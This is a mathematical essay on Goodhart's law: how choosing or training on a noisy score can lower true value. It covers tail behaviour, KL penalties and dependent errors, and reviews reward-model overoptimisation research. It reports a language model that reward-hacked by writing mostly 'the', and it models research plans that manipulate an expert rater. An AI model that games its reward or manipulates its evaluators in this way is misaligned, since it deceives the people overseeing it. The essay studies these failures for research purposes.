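When value and noise both have exponential tails and the value's tail is thinner, enlarging the pool soon stops helping. If the value has rate 2 and the noise has rate 1, the winner's expected value is 0.98 with 100 candidates and 1.00 with 1,000, and it never exceeds 1. Choosing by true value would give 3.74 with 1,000 candidates. With the rates swapped and 1,000 candidates, the winner's expected value is 7.18, compared with 7.49 when choosing by true value.

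Suppose the noise has a Pareto tail with index α and the value has one with index α + g. If g is below 1, the winner's value grows like n^((1−g)/α) with pool size n. If g is above 1, it rises and then falls back to E[V], so there is a best pool size. Kwa and colleagues simulated selection from pools of up to 65,536 candidates. They drew values from a normal distribution or a Student distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, and gave the values twice the standard deviation of the errors. With normal errors, the winner's value kept rising. With log-normal or Student errors, it peaked at a pool size between 100 and 1,000 in five of six cases, and at a much larger size in the sixth. With errors from a Lévy distribution, whose tail index is 1/2, selection never produced a clear gain.

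### Training with a divergence penalty

Training on a score is a softer kind of selection. The idealised form described earlier maximises the expected score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting distribution. For a new distribution Q with density q and a starting distribution Q₀ with density q₀, this divergence is

D(Q‖Q₀) = E_Q[ln(q/q₀)]

The KL divergence is the average, over the new outputs, of the natural logarithm of the factor by which training changed their probability. For example, keeping only the top 1% of outputs multiplies the density of each one kept by 100, so the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

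To find the optimum, let s = 1/β and let Q_s be the starting distribution after its density is multiplied by e^(sU) and renormalised. Substituting the density of Q_s into the definition gives

E_Q[U] − β·D(Q‖Q₀) = β·ln E[e^(sU)] − β·D(Q‖Q_s)

Only the last term depends on Q. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so Q_s is the best choice whenever E[e^(sU)] is finite.

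Since U = V + X, the factor e^(sU) is e^(sV)·e^(sX). The joint density f_V(v)·f_X(x) therefore becomes proportional to

[f_V(v)·e^(sv)]·[f_X(x)·e^(sx)]

Value and noise remain independent, and each moves to its own tilted mean.

For normal variables, the tilt raises the mean value by sσ² and the mean noise by sτ². The gain in value is therefore the usual normal fraction, σ²/(σ² + τ²), of the gain in score, whatever the penalty.

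If value and noise are exponential with rates λ and μ, their tilted means are 1/(λ − s) and 1/(μ − s). When the rates are equal, each contributes half of the score. When the value has the thinner tail (λ > μ), the expected noise grows without bound as s rises towards μ, while the expected value approaches 1/(λ − μ), the ceiling that applies to very high scores. Once s reaches μ, E[e^(sU)] is infinite and the problem has no finite optimum.

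This case contradicts a theorem of Kwa and colleagues, which states that if value and noise are independent and light-tailed, and the value has no upper bound, then the expected value at the optimum grows without limit as the penalty shrinks to zero. Their definition of light tails includes exponential ones. But with rates of 2 for the value and 1 for the noise, the expected value at the optimum is below 1 for every β above 1, and no optimum exists for smaller β. The theorem's conclusion holds when both tails are thinner than every exponential.

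With a Pareto tail in the score, E[e^(sU)] is infinite for every positive s, so no KL penalty, however large, produces a finite optimum. Kwa and colleagues show why by moving a little probability to enormous scores. When the score has tail x^(−3), raising the chance of a score above 10,000 to 1% increases the expected score by about 150, with a KL divergence of 0.22 nats. Raising the chance of a score above one million to 0.01% gives the same increase with a divergence of only 0.003 nats. Moving even less probability to even higher scores can make the gain arbitrarily large while keeping the divergence arbitrarily small. The share of the gain that is real depends on whether true value or noise produces the enormous scores. It is p when the two have equal tail indices and almost zero when the noise has a much heavier tail.

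The effect also appeared in a real training run of a language model with one billion parameters. The true value was a reward model's rating, and the added error was heavy-tailed and depended on how often the word "the" appeared. Training adjusted the penalty to aim for a divergence of 0.5. The model first wrote reasonable text that used "the" rather often, and later wrote little else, while its score passed one billion. Limiting the size of the rewards would have prevented this.

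If the mean score is finite, the expected top score among n candidates is also finite. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that if the score's tail is no heavier than about e^(−x^θ), the expected top score grows at most like (ln n)^(1/θ). This matches the rates above for normal tails (θ = 2) and exponential tails (θ = 1). The paper concludes that best-of-n selection avoids the severe failure possible under a divergence penalty. But bounding the score does not limit the loss of true value. If the noise has a tail like e^(−√x) and the value is normal, the top scorer's expected value still returns to E[V] as n grows.

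The two methods can be compared at the same divergence. The winner's rank among all possible scores, as a fraction u between 0 and 1, has density n·u^(n−1), so choosing the best of n has a divergence of

ln n − (n − 1)/n

which is 5.91 for n = 1,000. Tilting with that divergence raises the expected value from 2.29 to 2.43 for the normal pair in the table, and from 4.93 to 5.69 for the exponential pair. With rates of 2 for the value and 1 for the noise, however, tilting gives an expected value of only 0.90, compared with 1.00 for the best of 1,000, although its expected score is higher (9.8 compared with 8.2). Tilted scores vary widely, and the highest ones add almost nothing to a value near its ceiling, while the low ones reduce the average.

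### The overoptimisation experiments

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which proved the normal formula in 2022, also tested what happens as n grows. Its gold reward model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. With d as the square root of the divergence, the average gold reward of the top scorer followed

gold reward = d·(a − b·d)

with constants a and b for each proxy. The researchers chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000 and then confirmed it with n up to 60,000. Gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b). With independent normal noise, b would be close to zero. The paper attributes the gap between proxy and gold reward in the linear term to ordinary selection on noise, and the term with b mainly to answers outside the proxy's training range. Larger proxies had a smaller b.

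Results for single questions were far more erratic than the average. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer that one small proxy scored highest out of 10 was a sponge, with a gold reward of 0.48. The highest-scoring answer out of 100 was a tornado, with a gold reward of −0.34, and out of 30,000 it was a pothole, with 0.55.

The experiments also used reinforcement learning, which needed much more divergence than best-of-n selection for a similar gain. But the two methods looked much more alike on a plot of gold reward against proxy reward. Rules that select only on the score should behave this way, since they leave m(t) unchanged. The match was imperfect, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

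### Measurements of reward error

Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models have heavy-tailed ratings: a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Both rated 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Starling also rated 16,000 answers of up to 133 tokens written by the chat model Llama 2. The Pythia model's ratings of random text were approximately normal, as were Starling's ratings of the Llama 2 answers, though the latter were skewed slightly left. Starling's ratings of random text had a heavier right tail than a normal distribution, but the researchers found it unclear whether they were heavy-tailed.

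Because samples of this size contain few extreme scores, the researchers also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's answers, but Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to generate it. A model that produced it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in expected score. Choosing the best of 1.7 million answers would result in the same divergence. The search therefore found none of the enormous scores that a Pareto tail provides at little divergence.

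If value and error are independent, a heavy-tailed error makes the score heavy-tailed too, so these results suggest that the errors are thin-tailed. They are weaker evidence about which thin-tailed case applies, because a sample that looks normal even among its top few answers may still come from a distribution with an exponential tail beyond them.

Aouad and colleagues provide some evidence about the value's tail by plotting the gold rewards of 8,192 answers to each of four prompts. All four distributions were skewed left (skewness between −0.75 and −0.22), so they were not exactly normal. Their finding that reward optimisation resembles choosing among normal draws is therefore an approximation that works well in the range they tested.

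In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) looked for failures of best-of-n selection by testing 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of answers by score was at least as accurate as the average answer. The six exceptions were all on one set of programming problems. With one model, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at n = 32. With three others, choosing by score was already worse than choosing at random at n = 2, and by n = 32 accuracy had fallen by 7.6, 16.5 and 17.1 points. The 16.5-point drop was with a Starling model of the same size as the one whose ratings Kwa and colleagues found to be roughly normally distributed.

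Gui and colleagues then tested which statistics predict where limiting the number of candidates would help. The accuracy of the top-scoring answers in one half of the data predicted this almost perfectly in the other half, and so did the reward model's general accuracy at ranking answers. The spread of the scores' upper tail predicted it worse than chance. A thin-tailed score is therefore weak evidence that choosing the top-scoring answer will work well on a particular task.

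In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) come closer to measuring the error itself by separating the scores of correct and incorrect answers. They had six reward models rate 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. Correct answers usually scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect answers often had the larger variance. If all correct answers have one value and all incorrect answers have another, the two variances should be equal when errors are independent of value. The difference is therefore evidence that errors depend on value.

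It can also reverse the benefit of selection without any heavy tail. If both groups have normal scores and incorrect answers have the larger variance, the highest score among many answers almost surely belongs to an incorrect one. Yano and colleagues estimate that incorrect answers catch up at about

n = exp( (difference in means)² / (2·(difference in standard deviations)²) )

If correct answers score 2 points higher on average than incorrect ones, and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for incorrect ones, the best incorrect answer typically starts to outscore the best correct one at e^8, or about 3,000 answers. A test with a few dozen answers would show only improvement as more are added.

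### What a fall in true value rules out

An observed fall rules out every pair of value and noise distributions for which m(t) is a rising straight line: two normals, two exponentials with equal rates, and any independent value and noise that have the same distribution with a finite mean. This last group includes Pareto and log-normal pairs, so heavy-tailed noise alone is not enough to produce a fall.

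The shape of the noise density rules out further cases. Let g(x) be the slope of log f_X(x). Differentiating the ratio that defines m(t) gives

m′(t) = Cov( V, g(t − V) | U = t )

If log f_X is concave, its slope g never increases with x, so g(t − V) never decreases as V rises. Its covariance with V therefore cannot be negative, so m(t) never falls, whatever the distribution of the value. This result applies to normal, exponential and Laplace noise. Gui and colleagues derive it too, and also prove that the best-of-n curve cannot have more turning points than m. If m never falls for any prompt, neither the winner's expected value nor its average over prompts falls as n grows.

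If true value falls under pure selection, either the noise density is not log-concave or the noise depends on the value. The density can fail to be log-concave because it has heavy tails or because some measurements are precise and others noisy. Kwa and colleagues favour dependence on the value as an explanation of the 2022 experiments, because the reward models they measured had thin tails.

A rising curve rules out less, because choosing the best of n depends mainly on the top 1/n of scores. A defect in the top 0.01% is therefore very hard to detect with 100 candidates. In simulations by Gui and colleagues with a bounded value, Student errors with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom produced a clear fall by n = 512. Errors with 30 degrees of freedom did not, although their tail also leads to full reversion eventually.

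If value and noise are independent, candidates scoring above any cut-off have an average true value of at least E[V]. Choosing the best of n is equivalent to using a mixture of such cut-offs, because a candidate with a higher score is always more likely to be chosen than one with a lower score. The winner's expected true value is therefore at least that of a random candidate, however heavy the tails. This depends only on the ranking of the scores, so it still holds if they are rescaled. The three reward models did worse than random choice on programming problems, so their errors cannot have been independent of correctness.

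## When value and noise are not independent

Nearly every result so far assumes that a candidate's error is independent of its true value. Under that assumption, the average true value above a cut-off, M(t), is never below E[V]. Thomas and Kwa's proof of this relies on candidates with any given error being as good on average as everyone else. If large errors occur mostly among bad candidates, the average value of candidates with large errors is below E[V] before selection, and discarding the worst of them may not raise it to E[V].

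In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Thomas and Kwa ask readers, as an exercise, to find a case where the error averages zero at every true value, yet the expected value falls without limit as the cut-off rises. They give one in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*. Let V have a Laplace distribution with mean 0 and rate 1. Candidates with v ≥ 0 have no error. Those with v < 0 have an error of either v² − v or −(v² − v), each with probability 1/2. With the positive error, the score is v + (v² − v) = v², so a candidate worth −10 scores 100 half the time.

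A score of at least t can therefore come from a value of at least t, which has probability e^(−t)/2, or from a value below −√t and a lucky coin, which has probability e^(−√t)/4. The second is far more likely when t is large. Averaging over the two gives

M(t) = ( 2(t + 1)·e^(−t) − (√t + 1)·e^(−√t) ) / ( 2e^(−t) + e^(−√t) )

| Cut-off | Chance of scoring at least this | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
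| 1 | 1 in 3.6 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1 in 23 | −1.30 |
| 9 | 1 in 80 | −3.93 |
| 25 | 1 in 590 | −6.00 |
| 100 | 1 in 88,000 | −11.00 |

The bad candidates in this example have enormous errors. As a further exercise, Thomas and Kwa ask for a version in which the error's variance is at most 1 at every value. An error with two possible values is enough. Let L = v² − v. The error is L with probability 1/(1 + L²) and −1/L otherwise, so its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. A candidate worth −5 now gets an error of 30 with probability only 1/901, but that is still much more likely than a true value of 25. Nearly every score above 25 belongs to a candidate worth less than −5.

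### Correlated normals

The simplest kind of dependence is a correlation between two normal variables. Let V and X be jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, and let the error have mean 0. As in the independent case, m(t) is a straight line, and its slope s is the covariance of V with U divided by the variance of U. The covariance of V with U is a + c and the variance of U is a + b + 2c, so

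s = (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

m(t) = μ + s·(t − μ)

where μ is again the mean of V. The table takes noise twice as wide as the value, with a = 1, b = 4 and μ = 0.

| Covariance c | Correlation of value and noise | Share s | Expected value at a score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 1.14 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1.5 | −0.75 | −0.25 | −1.00 |

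The share is positive exactly when a + c is positive. When μ = 0, the error is (c/a)·V + R, where R is independent of V, so the score is (1 + c/a)·V + R. A negative c describes a rater who marks good candidates down and bad ones up. If a = 1, the score is pure noise at c = −1. At c = −1.5 it is −0.5V + R, so a higher score means a worse candidate.

The share can also exceed 1, as it does with a = 4, b = 1 and c = −1.5, where it is 1.25. This rater is too cautious, so the true values lie further from the average than the scores do. If the two variances are equal, the share is one half for every c above −a, and the covariance affects only the spread of the value around its mean at a given score.

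Majka and El-Mhamdi extended the theorem on normal variables to this correlated case, assuming that a is greater than b. This assumption guarantees that a + c is positive, because a covariance is never larger in size than √(ab), which is less than a when b is smaller than a. The assumption isn't necessary for the expected value to rise without limit, which still happens in the first three rows of the table, where b is four times a. Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that dependence doesn't change the nature of the Goodhart effect when value and noise both have thin tails, but this conclusion relies on their assumption. In the last row, stricter selection lowers the expected value without limit, which is a strong Goodhart's law by their own definition.

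### A shared scale

Value and noise can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Thomas and Kwa suggest that this is true of research plans, because more complicated plans tend to have larger effects on the world, good or bad, and are also harder to evaluate. Both value and error therefore have a larger variance among more complicated plans.

To model this, let V₀ and X₀ be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variances σ² and τ², and multiply both by the same positive factor S:

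V = S·V₀, X = S·X₀

S is independent of V₀ and X₀ and has a Pareto tail with index α. By Breiman's lemma, V and X also have Pareto tails with index α, and their tail constants are proportional to σ^α and τ^α.

For any fixed S = s, value and noise are independent normals with variances s²σ² and s²τ². The expected value at a score of t is then σ²t/(σ² + τ²), because s² cancels. Since this holds for every s, it also holds when nobody knows S:

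m(t) = σ²·t/(σ² + τ²)

With tail index 3 and noise twice as wide as the value, the share is 1/5 at every score. If value and noise were independent but each kept the same tail, the limiting share would be 1/9.

The shares differ because a huge score arises differently in the two cases. When V and X are independent, one of them must account for almost all of a huge score, and the noise is eight times as likely as the value to reach any given high level. With a shared scale, a huge score usually comes from a huge S, which enlarges value and noise together. V₀ and X₀ then need only be moderate, and they split the score as normal variables do. A funder who measured the two tails separately, however accurately, could not determine whether 1/9 or 1/5 is right.

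The higher average comes with worse failures. Let S be such that V and X have Student distributions with 3 degrees of freedom and scales 1 and 2. At a very high score, there is a 2.6% chance that true value makes up more than three quarters of the score, compared with 11% for the independent pair. At a score of 100, the shared-scale candidate has a 6% chance of a true value below −20. For the independent pair that chance is under 1 in 10,000, because candidates whose scores are mostly error have ordinary true values. With a shared scale, many of these candidates are plans with very high stakes, and some are very harmful.

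The result depends on the scale affecting value and noise equally. In the earlier health agency example, only the noise level varied between trials, and when it had no upper limit, the expected quality eventually fell back to its ordinary average. In an intermediate case, the noise is multiplied by S and the value only by √S, so impact grows more slowly than the difficulty of evaluation. If S has tail index 3, the noise has tail index 3 and the value has tail index 6. If value and noise were independent with these tails, m(t) would return to 0, but with the common factor it levels off at about 1.88·σ²/τ.

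A reader of Thomas and Kwa's post proposed elliptical distributions, a family that includes the shared-scale model, as an alternative to independence. Thomas and Kwa agreed that such a distribution could arise if every property of a plan affected both its value and its error. They found this less natural than independence, because a property that makes a rater irrationally approve of a plan probably doesn't also have a huge effect on the plan's value.

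Weaker forms of dependence can leave the Pareto share alone. Denuit and colleagues extend their analysis to the Farlie–Gumbel–Morgenstern copula, which multiplies the independent joint density by

1 + θ·(1 − 2F_V(v))·(1 − 2F_X(x))

where θ is between −1 and 1 and F_V(v) is the chance that V is at most v. When the error is huge, F_X(x) is close to 1 and the factor becomes 1 − θ + 2θ·F_V(v). This averages 1 over all candidates, and the same is true with the roles reversed, so the odds between a huge value and a huge error stay as they were.

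What changes is the ordinary value behind a huge error. Since 2F_V(v)·f_V(v) is the density of the larger of two independent values, the mean of that ordinary value becomes

(1 − θ)·E[V] + θ·E[larger of two values]

For a Pareto value with index 5 and noise with index 3, both starting at 1, m(t) returned to E[V] = 1.25 under independence. With dependence, its limit ranges from 1.11 at θ = −1 to 1.39 at θ = 1, so even this mild dependence can push the limit below E[V].

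### Errors that disappear for the best candidates

Thin-tailed errors don't guarantee success either. In a comment on the post, Kwa gave an example in which V is standard normal and the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. If the same normal error applied to every candidate, the expected value would be t/5, which grows without bound as t increases. Kwa suggested that it tends to 0 when the error is limited to candidates with V between −1 and 1.

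The limit is in fact 1. A very high score t can come from a value of t with no error, with density proportional to e^(−t²/2), or from an ordinary value with a large error, with density of roughly e^(−t²/8). The second dominates. For v between −1 and 1, the conditional density of the value is proportional to

e^(−v²/2)·e^(−(t − v)²/8) ∝ e^(−5v²/8 + tv/4)

The factor e^(tv/4) is a tilt like the one from exponential noise, but it strengthens as the score rises. The value therefore approaches 1, the top of the interval, with a remaining gap of about 4/(t − 5).

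| Score | Expected value in Kwa's example | Expected value, same error for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 4.00 |
| 50 | 0.91 | 10.00 |

Kwa's main point still holds after the correction. The expected value stays bounded, even though the only change from the successful case was to remove errors from some candidates. With independent normal noise, selection finds excellent candidates partly because they are overrated as often as mediocre ones. Without errors of their own, the excellent candidates lose to mediocre ones with lucky errors. The expected value in the table also falls from 0.88 to 0.29, which could never happen with independent normal noise.

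The result would be worse if only candidates with values between −3 and −1 had errors. By the same argument, the expected value would then approach −1, which is below average. This would happen even though every error is either zero or normally distributed, and the errors average zero at every value.

In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Thomas and Kwa describe a hopeful case in which some really good plans may be easier to evaluate, as when a computer can check a formal proof. Accurate scores for the best plans help a selector who knows which scores to trust, but not one who ranks all plans by score alone, because the unchecked plans can still score higher.

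### Errors with a heavier tail at some values

In general, the density of the value among candidates who score at least t is proportional to

f_V(v)·P(X ≥ t − v | V = v)

When value and noise are independent, the second factor uses the same error distribution for every v. If that distribution varies with v, strict selection favours the values at which extreme errors are most common.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang use this in their Theorem 6 to make the expected value fall without limit. Values are never positive, and −V is exponential with rate 1, so the ordinary mean is −1. At each value v, the error is a fixed negative number half the time, and otherwise follows a power law with tail index 3 + 1/(1 − v). The index is 4 for the best candidates, at v = 0, and falls towards 3 as candidates get worse. The other constants give the error mean 0 and the same variance at every value. (The fixed negative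 error in the proof is twice what a mean of 0 requires, but this slip doesn't affect the upper tail or the theorem.)

Write h for −v. At a high cut-off t, the log-density of h is, up to smaller terms,

−h − ln t/(1 + h)

The first term is the rarity of very bad candidates, and the second is the advantage their heavier tail gives them. The sum is largest at h = √(ln t) − 1, so the typical accepted value keeps falling, but extremely slowly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the expected value falls at least as fast as a constant times √(ln t). At a score a million times the scale of the errors, the most likely value is about −2.7, and fewer than one candidate in 10^18 scores that high. The theorem shows that the expected value can fall without limit even when the errors have zero mean and the same variance at every value, but not that this is likely in any realistic selection.

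Majka and El-Mhamdi also study an exponential goal with a dependent, heavy-tailed error. They exhibit a case of over-optimisation whose rate is inversely proportional to how heavy the error's tail is. A simple model shows how a failure of this kind can happen at less extreme scores. Let V be exponential with rate 1, and let the error at value v have tail index 3 + v, so that better candidates have thinner-tailed errors. A candidate worth v reaches a high cut-off t with probability of about t^(−3 − v), and since t^(−v) = e^(−v·ln t), the value among accepted candidates is exponential with rate 1 + ln t. Its mean is

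M(t) ≈ 1/(1 + ln t)

This average is 0.18 at a cut-off of 100, compared with 1 for all candidates, and it tends to 0, the lowest possible value, as the cut-off rises. About one candidate in 5.6 million scores above 100. With independent Pareto errors, the average would only have returned to 1.

Dependence can also help. If V is exponential and the error at value v has tail index 3 + 1/(1 + v), the best candidates have the heaviest errors, and the expected value grows like √(ln t). Independent errors with a Pareto tail would lead to full reversion. Thomas and Kwa's recommendations for using AI to generate alignment research accordingly include having a reason to think that dependence works in one's favour.

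### Do real proxies have independent errors?

A review posted under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* praises the use of mathematics but calls the assumptions "too toyish for most applications". In the reviewer's view, a proxy usually fails because it behaves differently in different domains. People choose it because it tracks the true value in ordinary circumstances, but elsewhere it may be unrelated or opposed to the true value. A smile on a human-looking face usually means a happy human, but not in a world with far more lifelike dolls than people. An expert who reads a research proposal usually judges it well, but not if the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation. The reviewer doesn't expect such failures to behave at all like independent random noise.

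In replies to this and similar objections, the authors concede that independence is a strong assumption and probably the biggest weakness of the post. They defend it as a toy model. Some properties of a plan, such as a solution to a real technical problem, raise its rating by making it better. Others, such as sophisticated words and an optimistic tone, raise the rating without improving the plan. If the two kinds of property occur separately and their effects add together, V and X are roughly independent. The most extreme errors might come from tricking the rater into typing a very large number, which need not affect the plan's value much. Kwa later wrote that independence cannot be weakened in any obvious way, and that without it the outcome depends mostly on how good the most overrated plans are.

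That last remark brings the two positions closer together. Suppose that 9,999 plans in 10,000 are honest, with value and error both standard normal. The remaining one is manipulative. Its value averages −5, and its score is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, whatever its value. If π(t) is the chance that a plan with score t is manipulative, then

m(t) = (1 − π(t))·t/2 − 5·π(t)

| Score | Chance of scoring at least this | Chance that the plan is manipulative | Expected value |
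|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 430 | 0.1% | 1.99 |
| 6 | 1 in 75,000 | 5% | 2.61 |
| 7 | 1 in 740,000 | 39% | 0.16 |
| 8 | 1 in 2.6 million | 92% | −4.31 |

The reviewer is right that the independent model misses this. Someone who had tested the ratings on a few thousand plans would have found that the formula t/2 fit well, and would have expected a plan with a score of 8 to be worth 4. The outcome still depends on a comparison of tails, but the tails are now those of the scores in each domain. Manipulative plans become the majority at high scores because their scores have the wider distribution, and the score at which this happens depends on how rare they are. As the score increases, the expected value approaches the average value of whichever domain supplies the highest scores.

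The floor at E[V] also led to a disagreement about what the original theorems imply. One reader objected to calling an outcome "catastrophic" when it is no worse than the starting point, and feared that an AI company might read the result as proof that optimising a proxy does no harm. The authors replied that outcomes below the average are impossible only because they assumed independence, and that other researchers had already modelled the more harmful failures. They added that the average itself may be disastrous, because a system powerful enough to carry out any plan could irreversibly put the world into a random state if its plan were no better than a random one.
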